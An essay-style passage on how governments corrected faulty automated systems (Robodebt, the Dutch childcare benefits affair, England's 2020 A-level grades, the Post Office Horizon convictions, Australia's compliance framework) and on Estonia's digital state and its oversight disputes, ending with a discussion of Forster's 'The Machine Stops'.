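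Few people would go to court over €10 a month. The Austrian customer won a final decision, then had to return to court to enforce it, and the enforcing court had to send questions to the EU Court of Justice before it could continue. The answer binds other national courts that face the same issue, so other people benefit too. But each person still needs to know that a computer decided her case, and to have enough time or money to complain. A ministry could therefore keep making the same mistake in thousands of cases that never reach a judge, even if it lost every case that did.

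Courts are also better at stopping a system than at replacing it. Without SyRI, Dutch authorities could still investigate fraud by other means. But if software were the only way a country could pay housing support, a judge who switched it off would cut off support to every family, including those whose payments were correct. She would probably let the faulty system keep running while the ministry fixed it.

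## Government algorithm scandals that ended in correction

Governments have abandoned faulty automated systems, sometimes at great expense. In four cases from Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, the people affected waited between four days and more than twenty years for a correction. A court helped end one of these systems, as another court ended SyRI, but in two of the cases judges enforced the mistake for years.

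### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on a recipient's income each fortnight, but the tax office records her income for the whole year. The Robodebt scheme compared the two. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, it issued a debt notice without human oversight if the comparison suggested an overpayment. A recipient could avoid this by producing payslips, often from years earlier. If she didn't, the system divided her annual income by 26 and assumed she had earned that amount every fortnight.

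Suppose a student receives A$560 a fortnight for half a year while she has no income, then works for the other half and claims nothing. Her payment would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 in a fortnight. (The numbers are invented and the rule is simplified.)

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
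| Benefit she received | A$560 | A$0 |
| Benefit averaging would allow | A$110 | Not claimed |
| Supposed overpayment | A$450 | A$0 |

She gets a bill for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging works only for people whose pay hardly changes. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that it was unlikely to be accurate for students and others without standard full-time hours. Officials had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and often asked employers for records, but under Robodebt a mismatch could be enough to raise a debt.

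Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal that hears welfare appeals later reached the same view in numerous cases. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and each one helped only the person who had appealed. The government could have appealed to get a ruling that settled the matter for everyone, but it accepted each loss and kept sending notices.

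A binding decision took two lawsuits. In February 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government cancelled the debt before a judge could rule on income averaging. Deanna Amato sued next, after the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700 to pay a debt it had calculated by averaging. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, conceded her case and agreed to orders declaring the demand invalid.

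By then the scheme had run for more than four years. It had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund more than A$720 million, cancel about A$400 million in further demands, and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt scheme*. Divided equally among 400,000 people, the compensation would be A$280 each.

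Voters had little to do with stopping Robodebt, since the governing coalition won an election in May 2019 while the scheme was running. They had more influence on what followed. TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* reports that the opposition Labor party promised an inquiry, won the 2022 election and set up a Royal Commission that August. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, had expected to find out how such an unreliable method could become government policy. In the preface to her 2023 report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The commission heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality, and it linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

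Evidence from the inquiry also led victims to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million, subject to court approval. About 450,000 people had joined the class action, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*, so the payment would average a little over A$1,000 each. The Attorney-General's Department set aside up to A$73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs.

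### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance and account for it afterwards. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score claims for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring claims. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so a foreign parent was more likely to face a check than a Dutch parent with the same claim.

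The rule that made a check so dangerous was separate from the model, and people applied it. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family might receive €12,000 and owe €1,500 of its own, but have receipts for only €1,300. It would have to repay the full €12,000, whereas recovering the benefit in proportion to the missing amount would cost it less than €200. The tax authority also treated many parents as fraudsters and refused to let them pay in instalments. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families received these bills, but not how large they were.

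In 2014 about 300 families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven lost their benefit, and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began to fight the decisions. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the families that August. Yet parents who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

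Two journalists, one at the newspaper *Trouw* and one at the broadcaster RTL, kept publishing their findings, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

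An election was already due that March, and voters did not punish Rutte. His party gained a seat, and in January 2022 he returned as prime minister in a coalition of the same four parties. This does not mean that voters approved of what had happened, since the pandemic dominated the campaign and they couldn't use one ballot to give separate verdicts on vaccines and childcare benefit.

Compensation has taken longer than the political crisis. The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000, and nearly 70,000 people applied before the deadline at the end of 2023. Officials recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. In 2025 many were still waiting for a decision on losses above the standard payment, such as a house they had been forced to sell. By then Palmen, whose memo had been ignored, was the junior minister in charge of redress.

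### England's A-level grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. For each subject, teachers predicted their pupils' grades and ranked the pupils from best to worst. Ofqual, the exams regulator, feared that the predictions would be too generous, so in larger classes it used only the ranking and calculated the grades from a formula:

share of pupils who get a grade = C + r × (q − p)

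C is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade. The formula then adjusts for how this year's pupils did in earlier exams: q is the share of them expected to get the grade, p is the share of the recent pupils expected to get it, and r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results are on record.

If nobody at a school had got an A* (the top grade) in physics for three years, and this year's pupils had done as well in earlier exams as the previous ones, the formula gave no A*s, however good the best pupil was. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions, which favoured private schools because they had more such classes.

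Ofqual had warnings about its grading method. The Royal Statistical Society offered expert help in April, but its experts declined to sign a long confidentiality agreement. In July a parliamentary committee asked whether the method would be fair to disadvantaged pupils. Scotland published results from a similar method on 4 August and dropped it a week later.

English pupils got their A-level results on 13 August 2020. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had used a formula that lowered about 280,000 of their teachers' predicted grades, nearly 40 per cent of the total. Teenagers protested outside the education ministry. On 17 August the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, and Ofqual announced that pupils would get their teacher's prediction unless the formula had given them a higher grade.

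The correction was quick but rough. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 28 per cent to 38 per cent, compared with 25 per cent the year before. Universities had already given away some places, so some pupils had to wait a year for theirs. Teachers' predictions can be biased too, and the reversal did nothing to check them, but it did give each pupil a grade chosen by somebody who knew her work.

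### The Post Office convictions

British post offices began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999 and 2000. It recorded how much money a branch should have in its till and made no decisions about people. Faults in the software sometimes made the recorded figure too high. Self-employed subpostmasters ran the branches, and their contracts made them responsible for losses. If Horizon showed £5,000 missing, a subpostmaster could pay it from her savings, or sign accounts she knew to be wrong and risk prosecution.

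The Post Office and other authorities obtained more than 900 convictions that relied on Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, mostly in cases the Post Office brought. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and subpostmasters could not search inside Horizon for that evidence. The Post Office also failed to disclose problems it knew about, and it told many subpostmasters who rang its helpline that nobody else had reported such losses.

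The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013 investigators hired by the Post Office reported faults in its Horizon software. In December 2019, 555 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates won the decisive High Court judgment, which found that Horizon's errors could have caused the losses. They had settled a few days earlier for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal costs and the investors who had paid for the case. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but by the start of 2024 courts had overturned fewer than 100 in total.

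In January 2024 ITV showed a drama about Bates over four nights. Six days after the last episode, the government promised a law to overturn the remaining convictions, and Parliament passed it in May. Scotland followed with its own. Some lawyers disliked the precedent of a legislature reversing court verdicts, and the law probably cleared a few guilty people. Ministers judged this better than years of separate appeals by people who were often old or ill.

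Parliament overturned the convictions, but post offices were still using a later version of the Horizon system in 2025 because its replacement was late.

### Why one correction took four days

| | People or decisions affected | First clear warning | What forced the change | Time taken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | About 280,000 lowered grades | Spring and summer 2020 | Protest after results day | 4 days | Teachers' predictions |
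| Robodebt | More than 400,000 people | Late 2014 | The Amato case | More than 4 years | Refunds, compensation and an inquiry |
| Dutch childcare benefit | About 40,000 recognised parents | 2014 to 2017 | Journalists, members of parliament and a change of case law | More than 5 years from the Eindhoven decisions | At least €30,000 each, with further claims unfinished in 2025 |
| Horizon | More than 900 convictions, and thousands of unproven losses | 2009 at the latest | A High Court case, then a television drama | About 24 years from the first convictions | Convictions quashed by law, and compensation |

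The best explanation for how quickly England reversed its A-level grades is that so many people suffered the same harm at the same time and knew it. A pupil who opened her results on 13 August could compare them with her teacher's expectations and her friends' results the same day. Swedish pensioners were in a similar position when their payments fell. Robodebt notices went out over four years to people who did not know one another, and some believed they must have made a mistake. Subpostmasters were isolated too, and the Post Office's helpline made this worse. The ITV drama revealed little beyond what reporters and judges had already established, but it told millions of people in the same week. The government then moved almost as fast as it had over the A-levels.

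A manual fallback also helped. Ofqual already had the teachers' predictions on file, so Williamson could replace the grades in a day. Australia needed no replacement for Robodebt, because a government can stop sending out false debts without hurting anybody, but it still took over four years to stop. A fallback seems to speed up a correction once a government has decided to make one, but to do little to prompt that decision.

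Having an obvious minister to blame explains little. Williamson was easy to blame, but so were the ministers behind Robodebt, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and prime minister when it ended. The Post Office was different because it was a state-owned company run at arm's length, so ministers of several governments could describe its prosecutions as a matter for its managers.

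Courts both helped and hindered correction. The Amato case ended income averaging, and the High Court judgment made the Horizon appeals possible. Before that, British courts had convicted people on Horizon's figures, and Dutch judges had approved the rule that ruined families. A wrong ruling can be worse than none, since officials can quote it to the next person who complains. The successful cases differed in having evidence about the system as a whole. Judges who dealt with one subpostmaster at a time saw a shortfall in one person's accounts, while the High Court considered 555 subpostmasters together, along with technical records from Fujitsu.

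Journalists reported persistently on all three slow cases, so it is hard to say how much they sped up the corrections. *Computer Weekly* began writing about Horizon fifteen years before the law that quashed the convictions. The A-level case ended too quickly for persistent reporting. In the slow cases, journalists were probably necessary because official channels had failed, but their work was plainly not enough.

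Two other differences may matter as much. In the Australian, Dutch and Post Office cases, the state had accused the complainants of taking money that was not theirs, so officials had a reason to disbelieve them. Nobody had accused the A-level pupils of anything, and many had parents who knew how to reach a newspaper or a member of parliament. Correcting the A-level grades also cost the treasury little, whereas ending Robodebt meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars that the government had counted as savings.

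Four cases are too few to separate all these causes. England's grades differed from the other three cases in nearly every respect, so any of the causes would fit. Visible and simultaneous harm is a somewhat better supported explanation than the rest because of Horizon. The victims, the evidence and the accusation in that case stayed much the same, and the government acted once the public learned of the harm all at once.

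### The fault that came back in Australia

Australia's earlier scandal did not protect it from another one. In April 2022 parliament amended the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules under which unemployed people can lose their benefit for failing to look for work or attend appointments. Until then, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone in the final penalty stage who had failed repeatedly without a reasonable excuse. The amendment changed "must" to "may", so that officials would first consider whether a penalty was appropriate. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might keep her payment.

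The software did not change when officials gained new discretion. It still cancelled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that she had no reasonable excuse for her third failure in the penalty stage. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that officials had not exercised their discretion either. Every such cancellation until July 2024 was unlawful. According to the Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the 985 unlawful cancellations affected 964 people, 46 per cent of whom were Indigenous, compared with 16 per cent of users of the employment service.

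No one appears to have intended to defy parliament. The employment department thought the amendment merely described what it was already doing. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automated process, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021 Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked about the change from "must" and called a discussion "critically important", but it then accepted the department's assurance that nothing would change. Elected members had debated and passed a law that had no effect on the decisions it was about, a small, documented instance of hollowing out in the execution step.

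The 2022 act also required the department to set rules for the fair use of technology in employment services. After the Royal Commission into Robodebt reported, the department postponed this safeguard so that it would match the government's wider response. The rules were still a draft when public consultation closed in September 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

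Checks of the system revealed more faults. One, which staff had found in 2020, kept people in the penalty stage too long. The Saturday Paper reports that an attempted fix in October 2023 caused the same harm to a new group of people. In a June 2025 review, the consultancy Deloitte could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound. Another fault generally caused the system to cancel payments too early when people did not get back in touch within four weeks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers such cancellations from December 2020 to the end of 2025.

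The known scale of the problem has grown. In October 2026 the government began inviting more than 50,000 people to claim compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The Ombudsman's second report cites an analysis in *The Guardian* that put the number of people whose payments were illegally cancelled above 300,000.

In some respects this correction has gone better than Robodebt. The head of the department paused the first group of unlawful cancellations without waiting for a court, about two years and three months after they began. By December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,964, an average of about A$1,450 each. But the Ombudsman found the remedy unfair, because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses the department had caused. He also suggested that the stigma of unemployment may have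 contributed to weak oversight of the private firms that report people's failures.

The department resumed two kinds of penalty on 26 October 2026. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups objected because they considered the safeguards inadequate. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan expected most of the remaining penalties to return in early 2027, with people involved in key decisions. The government has budgeted A$44 million, largely for those decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). Australia has therefore kept the penalties and the software, and is paying to restore some of the human judgement that automation had removed.

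### Faults that nobody has found

The four scandals show that courts, parliaments and the press can still force a government to give up an automated system, even when the government has said for years that nothing is wrong. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because nobody can count the faults that remain hidden.

These cases probably also make correction look faster than it is. Suppose every hidden fault has a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year (an invented figure), and a researcher looks at a large group of them after ten years. About 35 per cent would still be hidden (0.9<sup>10</sup>). She could study only the exposed faults, which would have taken 4.6 years on average to come out, but the average for the whole group would be ten years once all of them had emerged. The bias would be larger still if some faults, such as a scoring model that turns away a few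 hundred people a year who have nothing in common, were much harder to detect than others.

The Targeted Compliance Framework was fairly easy to check once somebody thought of it, because a lawyer could see that the software treated a "may" in the law as a "must". To look for less obvious faults, a government could choose a thousand automated decisions at random each year, have officials redo them by hand from the original documents, and publish how many came out differently. All four scandals began instead with people who had been harmed and had to convince someone else that the computer was wrong.

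## Estonia as a test of automation with public trust

Estonia has run much of its government through linked software for 25 years, without a scandal on the scale of Robodebt. About half of its voters cast their ballots online, and its elections are competitive. This suggests that automating a state does not always hollow out its democracy, since Estonia should have been among the first to show the damage. But most Estonian systems apply fixed rules, and the country's recent disputes were mainly about officials reading people's records, so Estonia is a better test of trust in shared data than of trust in AI.

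### How the digital state works

Every resident has a personal code and an identity card with a chip. Residents use the card with one PIN to prove who they are and with a second PIN to sign documents, and these signatures are as binding as those on paper. Solvak and Lauringson, in *A case study of the public sector digital ecosystem in Estonia*, credit this universal identity and a data exchange called X-Road with exponential growth in the use of digital services. Lauringson manages the briefing centre that presents "e-Estonia" to visitors, so she has a professional interest in the success story.

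X-Road, Estonia's data exchange, dates from 2001 and connects databases that stay separate. According to GovInsider's *Estonia’s X-Road*, each ministry developed its own computer systems after independence in 1991, and the exchange now links more than 450 public and private organisations. If the benefits office needs an address, for example, its software requests it from the population register, so the office doesn't need a copy of the whole register.

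Residents should have to give the state each piece of information only once. e-Estonia's *X-road*, a page on the country's promotional website, mentions that the police can also get information from the health system and the tax authority. Storing data in separate places limits what a thief could steal from any one of them, but it does much less to limit what an official with the right permissions can combine.

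The main safeguard that citizens can use themselves is the data tracker, a log on the government portal that shows which agencies have looked at their records. According to Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each database's owner must build its own connection to the log. Joining is voluntary, and in November 2026 the tracker covered 22 databases, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The government has approved a bill to extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. If 300 is roughly the total, the tracker now covers about 7 per cent of state databases, though these may include some of the busiest. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, credits the tracker with exposing several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

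### From a birth to a payment

Since 2019, Estonian parents have not had to apply for most family benefits. When a woman gives birth in Tartu, the hospital reports it electronically and the baby gets a personal code in the population register. The parents then register a name. Software at the Social Insurance Board finds the new entry through X-Road, checks where the family lives and how many children it has, and works out which benefits it can receive. The board then sends the parents an offer. One parent logs in to confirm who should get the money and in which account, and the payments begin.

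Estonia's child benefit is a flat amount that depends on the number of children, so nobody has to judge whether a family deserves it, and parents can check the amount in a minute. Automation also gets the benefit to families who might not have known about it, whereas Robodebt used automation to take money back.

Estonian employers report each worker's pay to the tax authority every month, so an agency with access to those reports would not need to average incomes as Robodebt did. But because the state asks residents for each piece of information only once, one wrong entry can mislead every agency that relies on it. The resident then has to get it corrected only once, but she may first have to find out which register the mistake came from.

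### Online voting and trust

People may use a service they don't trust because they have no other way to get what they need. In 2022, elderly people and prisoners complained that agencies increasingly offered services only online, according to the Chancellor of Justice's *The rule of law*. The Chancellor is an independent official who reviews whether laws and public bodies comply with the constitution.

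Internet voting is a better measure of trust, because Estonians can still vote on paper. About 2 per cent of voters used it when it began in the 2005 local elections, and the share had reached 51 per cent by the March 2023 parliamentary election. Few comparable countries have tried it. Norway tested internet voting in 2011 and 2013, then dropped it, and neither Latvia nor Lithuania uses it to elect its parliament.

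A voter can replace her online vote with a later one, which protects her if someone pressured her the first time. She can also use a phone to check that the server received the vote she cast. But she cannot watch the count as a party observer can watch people sort paper ballots. She has to rely on experts, who have not always agreed. In 2014, outside security researchers, including J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, recommended that Estonia stop using the system. The electoral authorities rejected their conclusions and later made the count easier for auditors to verify.

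Trust in online voting also follows party lines. Supporters of EKRE, a right-wing populist party, mostly vote on paper. In 2023 the party fell back in the count when officials added the online votes, and it challenged the result. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint. The 51 per cent figure therefore comes from a country where many people are comfortable with internet voting but a sizeable minority is suspicious of it.

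Estonians do not seem to have unusually high trust in their politicians. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, about 39 per cent of people across the participating countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government. Estonia was close to that average and behind Finland and Switzerland. Many people apparently use the state's software confidently but doubt the ministers in charge of it. That is healthier than blind faith in both, but it could mean that voters pay less attention to what ministers do with the software.

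### The identity-card flaw of 2017

On 30 August 2017, a Czech-led research group told Estonia about a flaw in the chips in its identity cards. Someone with enough computing power could have worked out a card's secret key from its public one and signed documents as the owner. The flaw affected about 760,000 cards, a number equal to more than half the country's population.

The government announced the problem within a week, although local elections were due in October. It took the risk of keeping the cards in use while engineers prepared a fix, then suspended the affected certificates on 3 November. People could update their cards from home or at a police office. Nobody has found a case of a criminal exploiting the flaw. In the October elections, 32 per cent of voters voted online, compared with 21 per cent in the local elections four years earlier, so the announcement did not cause a large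 shift back to paper ballots.

This was a good response to a fairly easy political problem. The flaw came from a foreign chip maker, and ministers could admit it without calling an earlier policy unlawful. The flaw affected most of the electorate at once, as the English exam grades affected a whole year of pupils. The disputes that began in 2025 were harder because Estonian agencies had caused the problem themselves and most people could not tell whether it had affected them.

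### Number-plate cameras

*Interior minister*, an article from the public broadcaster ERR, reports that Estonian police had more than 200 cameras that automatically read number plates. No law specifically governed them. Police could use the records to help trace a suspect's car, but the cameras also photographed everyone else who drove past.

Officials had known about the legal gap for years. In *MK-Estonia* (Iro, 2025), a reply to the newspaper of that name, the Data Protection Inspectorate says it had repeatedly pointed out weak rules for the police database and had even used the database in guidance as an example of bad regulation. In ERR's *Former justice chancellor* (2025), a man who held the office in the 2000s recalls telling parliament then about the same faults in police surveillance. He credits the media and legal experts with keeping up the pressure in 2025.

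That May the interior minister, Igor Taro, suspended the cameras. His predecessor, Lauri Läänemets, would have kept them running because he thought public safety outweighed the lack of a law (ERR, *Former interior minister would not have suspended license plate camera use*). An internal police review found that officers had used the data as intended but needed to justify their searches more clearly (ERR, *Estonian police*). The police were reviewing themselves, so the finding is weak evidence that nobody misused the cameras.

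Parliament rejected the first bill to legalise the system. A later law lets the police keep the data for up to six weeks and requires an annual data protection audit, according to ERR's *PPA ready to reintroduce license plate recognition cameras*. An officer who looks up a plate in a criminal investigation must also enter the case number. Parliament therefore kept the cameras and accepted most of what the police wanted, but added conditions that an auditor can check.

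### Bank records

The Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, exposed a second problem in July 2025. Estonia's enforcement register lets public bodies obtain bank data quickly and electronically. Her staff inspected it and found that the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, had viewed about 2,000 full bank statements without legal authority. The law allowed the unit to see only basic account information, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. ERR's *Tax Board and FIU to gain access to bank accounts* reports that state agencies had sent banks tens of thousands of requests altogether in little more than a year.

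Account holders could not easily have discovered this, even though a bank statement can show where someone shops, which doctor she pays and which causes she supports. The state did not require agencies to connect their bank queries to the data tracker until October 2026, so the public log would not have shown the problem. An official with the power to inspect the register found it.

Pakosta suspended access for the unit and for the tax authority that summer. The finance ministry drafted a fix, but Madise considered it unconstitutional too, so the government had to try again. In October 2026 parliament passed rules under which the unit may request a statement only for a specific case and only if it cannot get the information another way. The unit must record its reasons, and the Data Protection Inspectorate will review the requests. By then parliament had elected Madise president. At the end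 of October the law still needed her signature, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026).

The ministry also enforced the new tracker requirement by cutting the police and the Internal Security Service off from the register when they missed the 1 October deadline (ERR's *Ministry cuts police and ISS access to bank data register over tracker*). Few governments would do this to their own police over a missing privacy feature, even briefly. The head of the security service replied that the requirement did not apply to national security work and asked for access back (ERR's *KAPO requests access to bank data register after shutdown*).

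While its access was suspended, the Financial Intelligence Unit could not answer some foreign requests at all, according to ERR's *Financial Intelligence Unit awaits restoration of powers by Riigikogu*. The unit's head, Matis Mäeker, described how fast stolen money can move, with funds leaving for another country one day and reaching accounts at 14 institutions by the next. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, called the long interruption disproportionate. He had a point, since the government took most of a year to agree on a bill, but this did not answer Madise's objection that parliament had never made the decision.

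### The planned "superdatabase"

In 2025 parliament also passed a law that would have let the same unit combine records for large-scale analysis, including data mining and profiling. The unit could have worked with anonymous data and restored the names if necessary. President Alar Karis refused to sign it in early July because he thought it left too much to the agency's discretion. Madise had warned that she would probably take the law to the Supreme Court if he signed.

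When the unchanged law came back to the 101-seat chamber, nobody voted for it, as ERR's *Money laundering 'superdatabase' amendment fails to gain a single Riigikogu vote* reports. Seventy members voted against it, 17 abstained and 14 were absent. The vote clearly corrected the chamber's earlier decision, but it also raises the question of how closely members had read the law before passing it.

The government wanted the database to prevent another money-laundering case like the vast one centred on Danske Bank's Tallinn branch. Estonia received €48 million from the resulting American fine to build such a safeguard. ERR's *Ministry concerned over declining political will to fight money laundering in Estonia* describes a revised plan that leaves out private individuals' bank accounts. Another proposed change would notify people of a query five years later, if doing so no longer endangered an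 investigation. The head of the Chamber of Commerce and Industry, Mait Palts, argued that the profiling probably counted as high-risk AI under EU rules and that nobody had assessed its impact (ERR's *Customers granted right to learn of FIU bank account access*).

### Who made the corrections

A chancellor, a president, a data protection authority and eventually a parliamentary majority stopped these projects between elections, without voters having to remove a government. LHV, an Estonian bank, also refused to hand over statements and won in the first court to hear the case, though the unit has appealed. Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026) likewise credits courts and oversight bodies with acting as safeguards while ministries pushed security and efficiency projects, sometimes without enough openness.

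Democratic feedback worked here, but it came late and depended heavily on a few people. Police and financial investigators were using their systems before parliament wrote the rules, and a less persistent chancellor might have accepted the finance ministry's first fix. Kutti, in *Right to respect for family and private life*, points out that Estonia cannot impose a data protection fine on a public authority, so an agency that breaks the rules risks embarrassment and loss of access instead.

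On the other hand, parliament elected Madise president, even though she had caused the government so much trouble as an official. She received 71 votes, three more than she needed (ERR's *Estonia elects new president* (2026)). A government that wanted to escape scrutiny would probably not have welcomed her promotion.

### The robot judge that never existed

Estonia is reputed to have automated more than it has. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that the justice ministry had asked for a "robot judge" to settle small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). Almost three years later, the ministry published a denial, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), which calls the *Wired* article misleading and states that there had never been such a project "or even an ambition".

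The ministry did plan to automate payment orders further. A creditor claims a debt, and the court sends the debtor a demand. The simple procedure ends if she objects, but if she does nothing, the creditor can get an order and enforce it. One court department handles these claims, which make up about half of all civil cases. In 2022, software already generated and sent the documents, while officials still checked some details, such as debtors' addresses.

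That is a less exciting use of software than a robot judge, but it could affect more people. The software does not need to weigh evidence, because the claim succeeds if the debtor does not object. The main danger is that the demand goes to an old address and the debtor never learns that she had to object. Having a person check the address therefore protects her better than a more intelligent program would. At the time, the courts used machine learning only to transcribe hearings and remove names from published judgments.

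Some Estonian agencies decide cases without an official. Legislators have mostly authorised automated decisions agency by agency, within the EU's limits. The tax authority can issue certain decisions automatically, and so can the Unemployment Insurance Fund, which decides many benefit claims from data supplied by employers and other agencies. Automation suits these decisions when the law defines the conditions precisely and the registers contain the relevant facts, but it is much less suited to judging whether somebody had a good reason for leaving her job.

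### Does the design explain the trust?

The tracker that lets citizens see who has viewed their records cannot explain how Estonians came to trust the system, because it opened only in 2017 and covered four databases early on. By then X-Road was sixteen years old, and about 30 per cent of voters had voted online in the 2015 election. The identity card and the convenience of the services are more likely explanations for the early growth. Safeguards may matter more for keeping trust after something goes wrong, and the rapid disclosure in 2017 probably helped preserve it.

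History and size do not explain everything either. Estonia left the Soviet Union with few computer systems to replace and new institutions to build. It has 1.4 million people, so a minister, a bank lawyer and a journalist may well know one another. But Latvia and Lithuania are also small and left the Soviet Union at the same time, and neither has adopted internet voting for parliamentary elections. Memories of the Soviet secret police could also have made Estonians more suspicious of linked databases.

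Danes also do most of their business with the state online, although Denmark has more than four times as many people as Estonia and no Soviet past. Another explanation may be that people accept digital government when the offices behind it already work well. Capable offices are not a sufficient safeguard, however, since the Netherlands had them too and they still ruined thousands of families over childcare benefit. Estonia's flat payments and complete registers may have given it fewer chances to make such a mistake.

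Expanding the tracker could help to separate these causes, if parliament passes the bill. Researchers could ask people how much they trust the police and the health service before each database joins, and again a year later. If trust changed only for the newly connected agencies, the tracker would probably be the cause. If it changed equally for all agencies, a popular minister or a good year for the economy would be a more likely cause. Trust might also fall at first, when people discover how often officials look at their data.

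### From fixed rules to judgement

Estonia's successes mostly involve tasks where residents can check the result against a rule. The projects that caused disputes are moving away from such tasks.

| Task | What the software settles | What a resident could check |
|---|---|---|
| Child benefit | How many eligible children the register shows | The number of children and the published amount |
| Payment order | Whether the debtor objected in time | The date and her own reply |
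| Number-plate camera | Which car passed | Whether it was hers |
| Profiling of financial data | Whether a pattern looks suspicious | Very little, and perhaps only years later |

Traffic enforcement may cross that line first. In March 2025 the government was considering a system that would photograph drivers and automatically issue tickets for using a phone or not wearing a seat belt, according to Biometric Update's *Estonia floats LPR and traffic monitoring AI, critics fear FRT*. Reading a number plate has one correct answer, but deciding whether a driver was holding a phone or scratching her ear requires interpreting the picture and choosing a threshold. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026) reports that the head of the police said in 2025 that the aim was to combine the entire network of public cameras with AI that detects violations and responds automatically.

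Estonia's best-known safeguard, the access log, would need to change for such systems. The log can show a woman that a police officer opened her file, and she can ask why. If a model scans every resident's records each night, everyone's log contains the same entry, and she can't tell from it whether the model flagged her. She would need to see the result, the reasons for it and some evidence that the model is usually right about people like her.

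Responsibility is also harder to assign when a result depends on several databases. A report by the lawyers Paul Keres and Andri Rohtla for the think tank Põhimõtte Koda concludes that Estonia is not a surveillance society but that independent oversight has fallen behind the technology (summarised in Russian in bb.lv's *Далеко ли до Таллина?*, 2026). Rules and inspectors mostly deal with one register at a time, and nobody is clearly responsible for what the state can learn by combining registers. The National Audit Office has begun to examine the Financial Intelligence Unit's queries to government databases, including whether anyone can review them afterwards. It expects to report in the third quarter of 2027 (ERR's *National Audit Office to analyze Financial Intelligence Unit data requests*).

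## Fiction about machines that rule behind human office-holders

No country has gone through the whole process of hollowing out, so the only complete accounts of it are fictional. Since at least 1909, writers have imagined people holding office while machines run things. Their stories can work as thought experiments that change one thing about a government and follow the consequences further than any researcher could observe them.

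### A committee that can only forward complaints

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and medical care at the press of a button. A Central Committee holds office, publishes the Machine's instruction book and announces changes, but the narrator thinks the Committee doesn't cause those changes, just as kings didn't cause the wars of their time. The Machine's designers are dead. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, so nobody understands the whole. UnHerd notes that people still mend the Machine but no longer develop it.

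In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti, who lectures on music, hears a gasping noise in her symphonies and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. It promises a repair. When none comes, she threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether other people have complained and gets no answer. She gets used to the noise and eventually hears it as part of the melody. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) connects this with a standard people had adopted long before, that things need only be "good enough".

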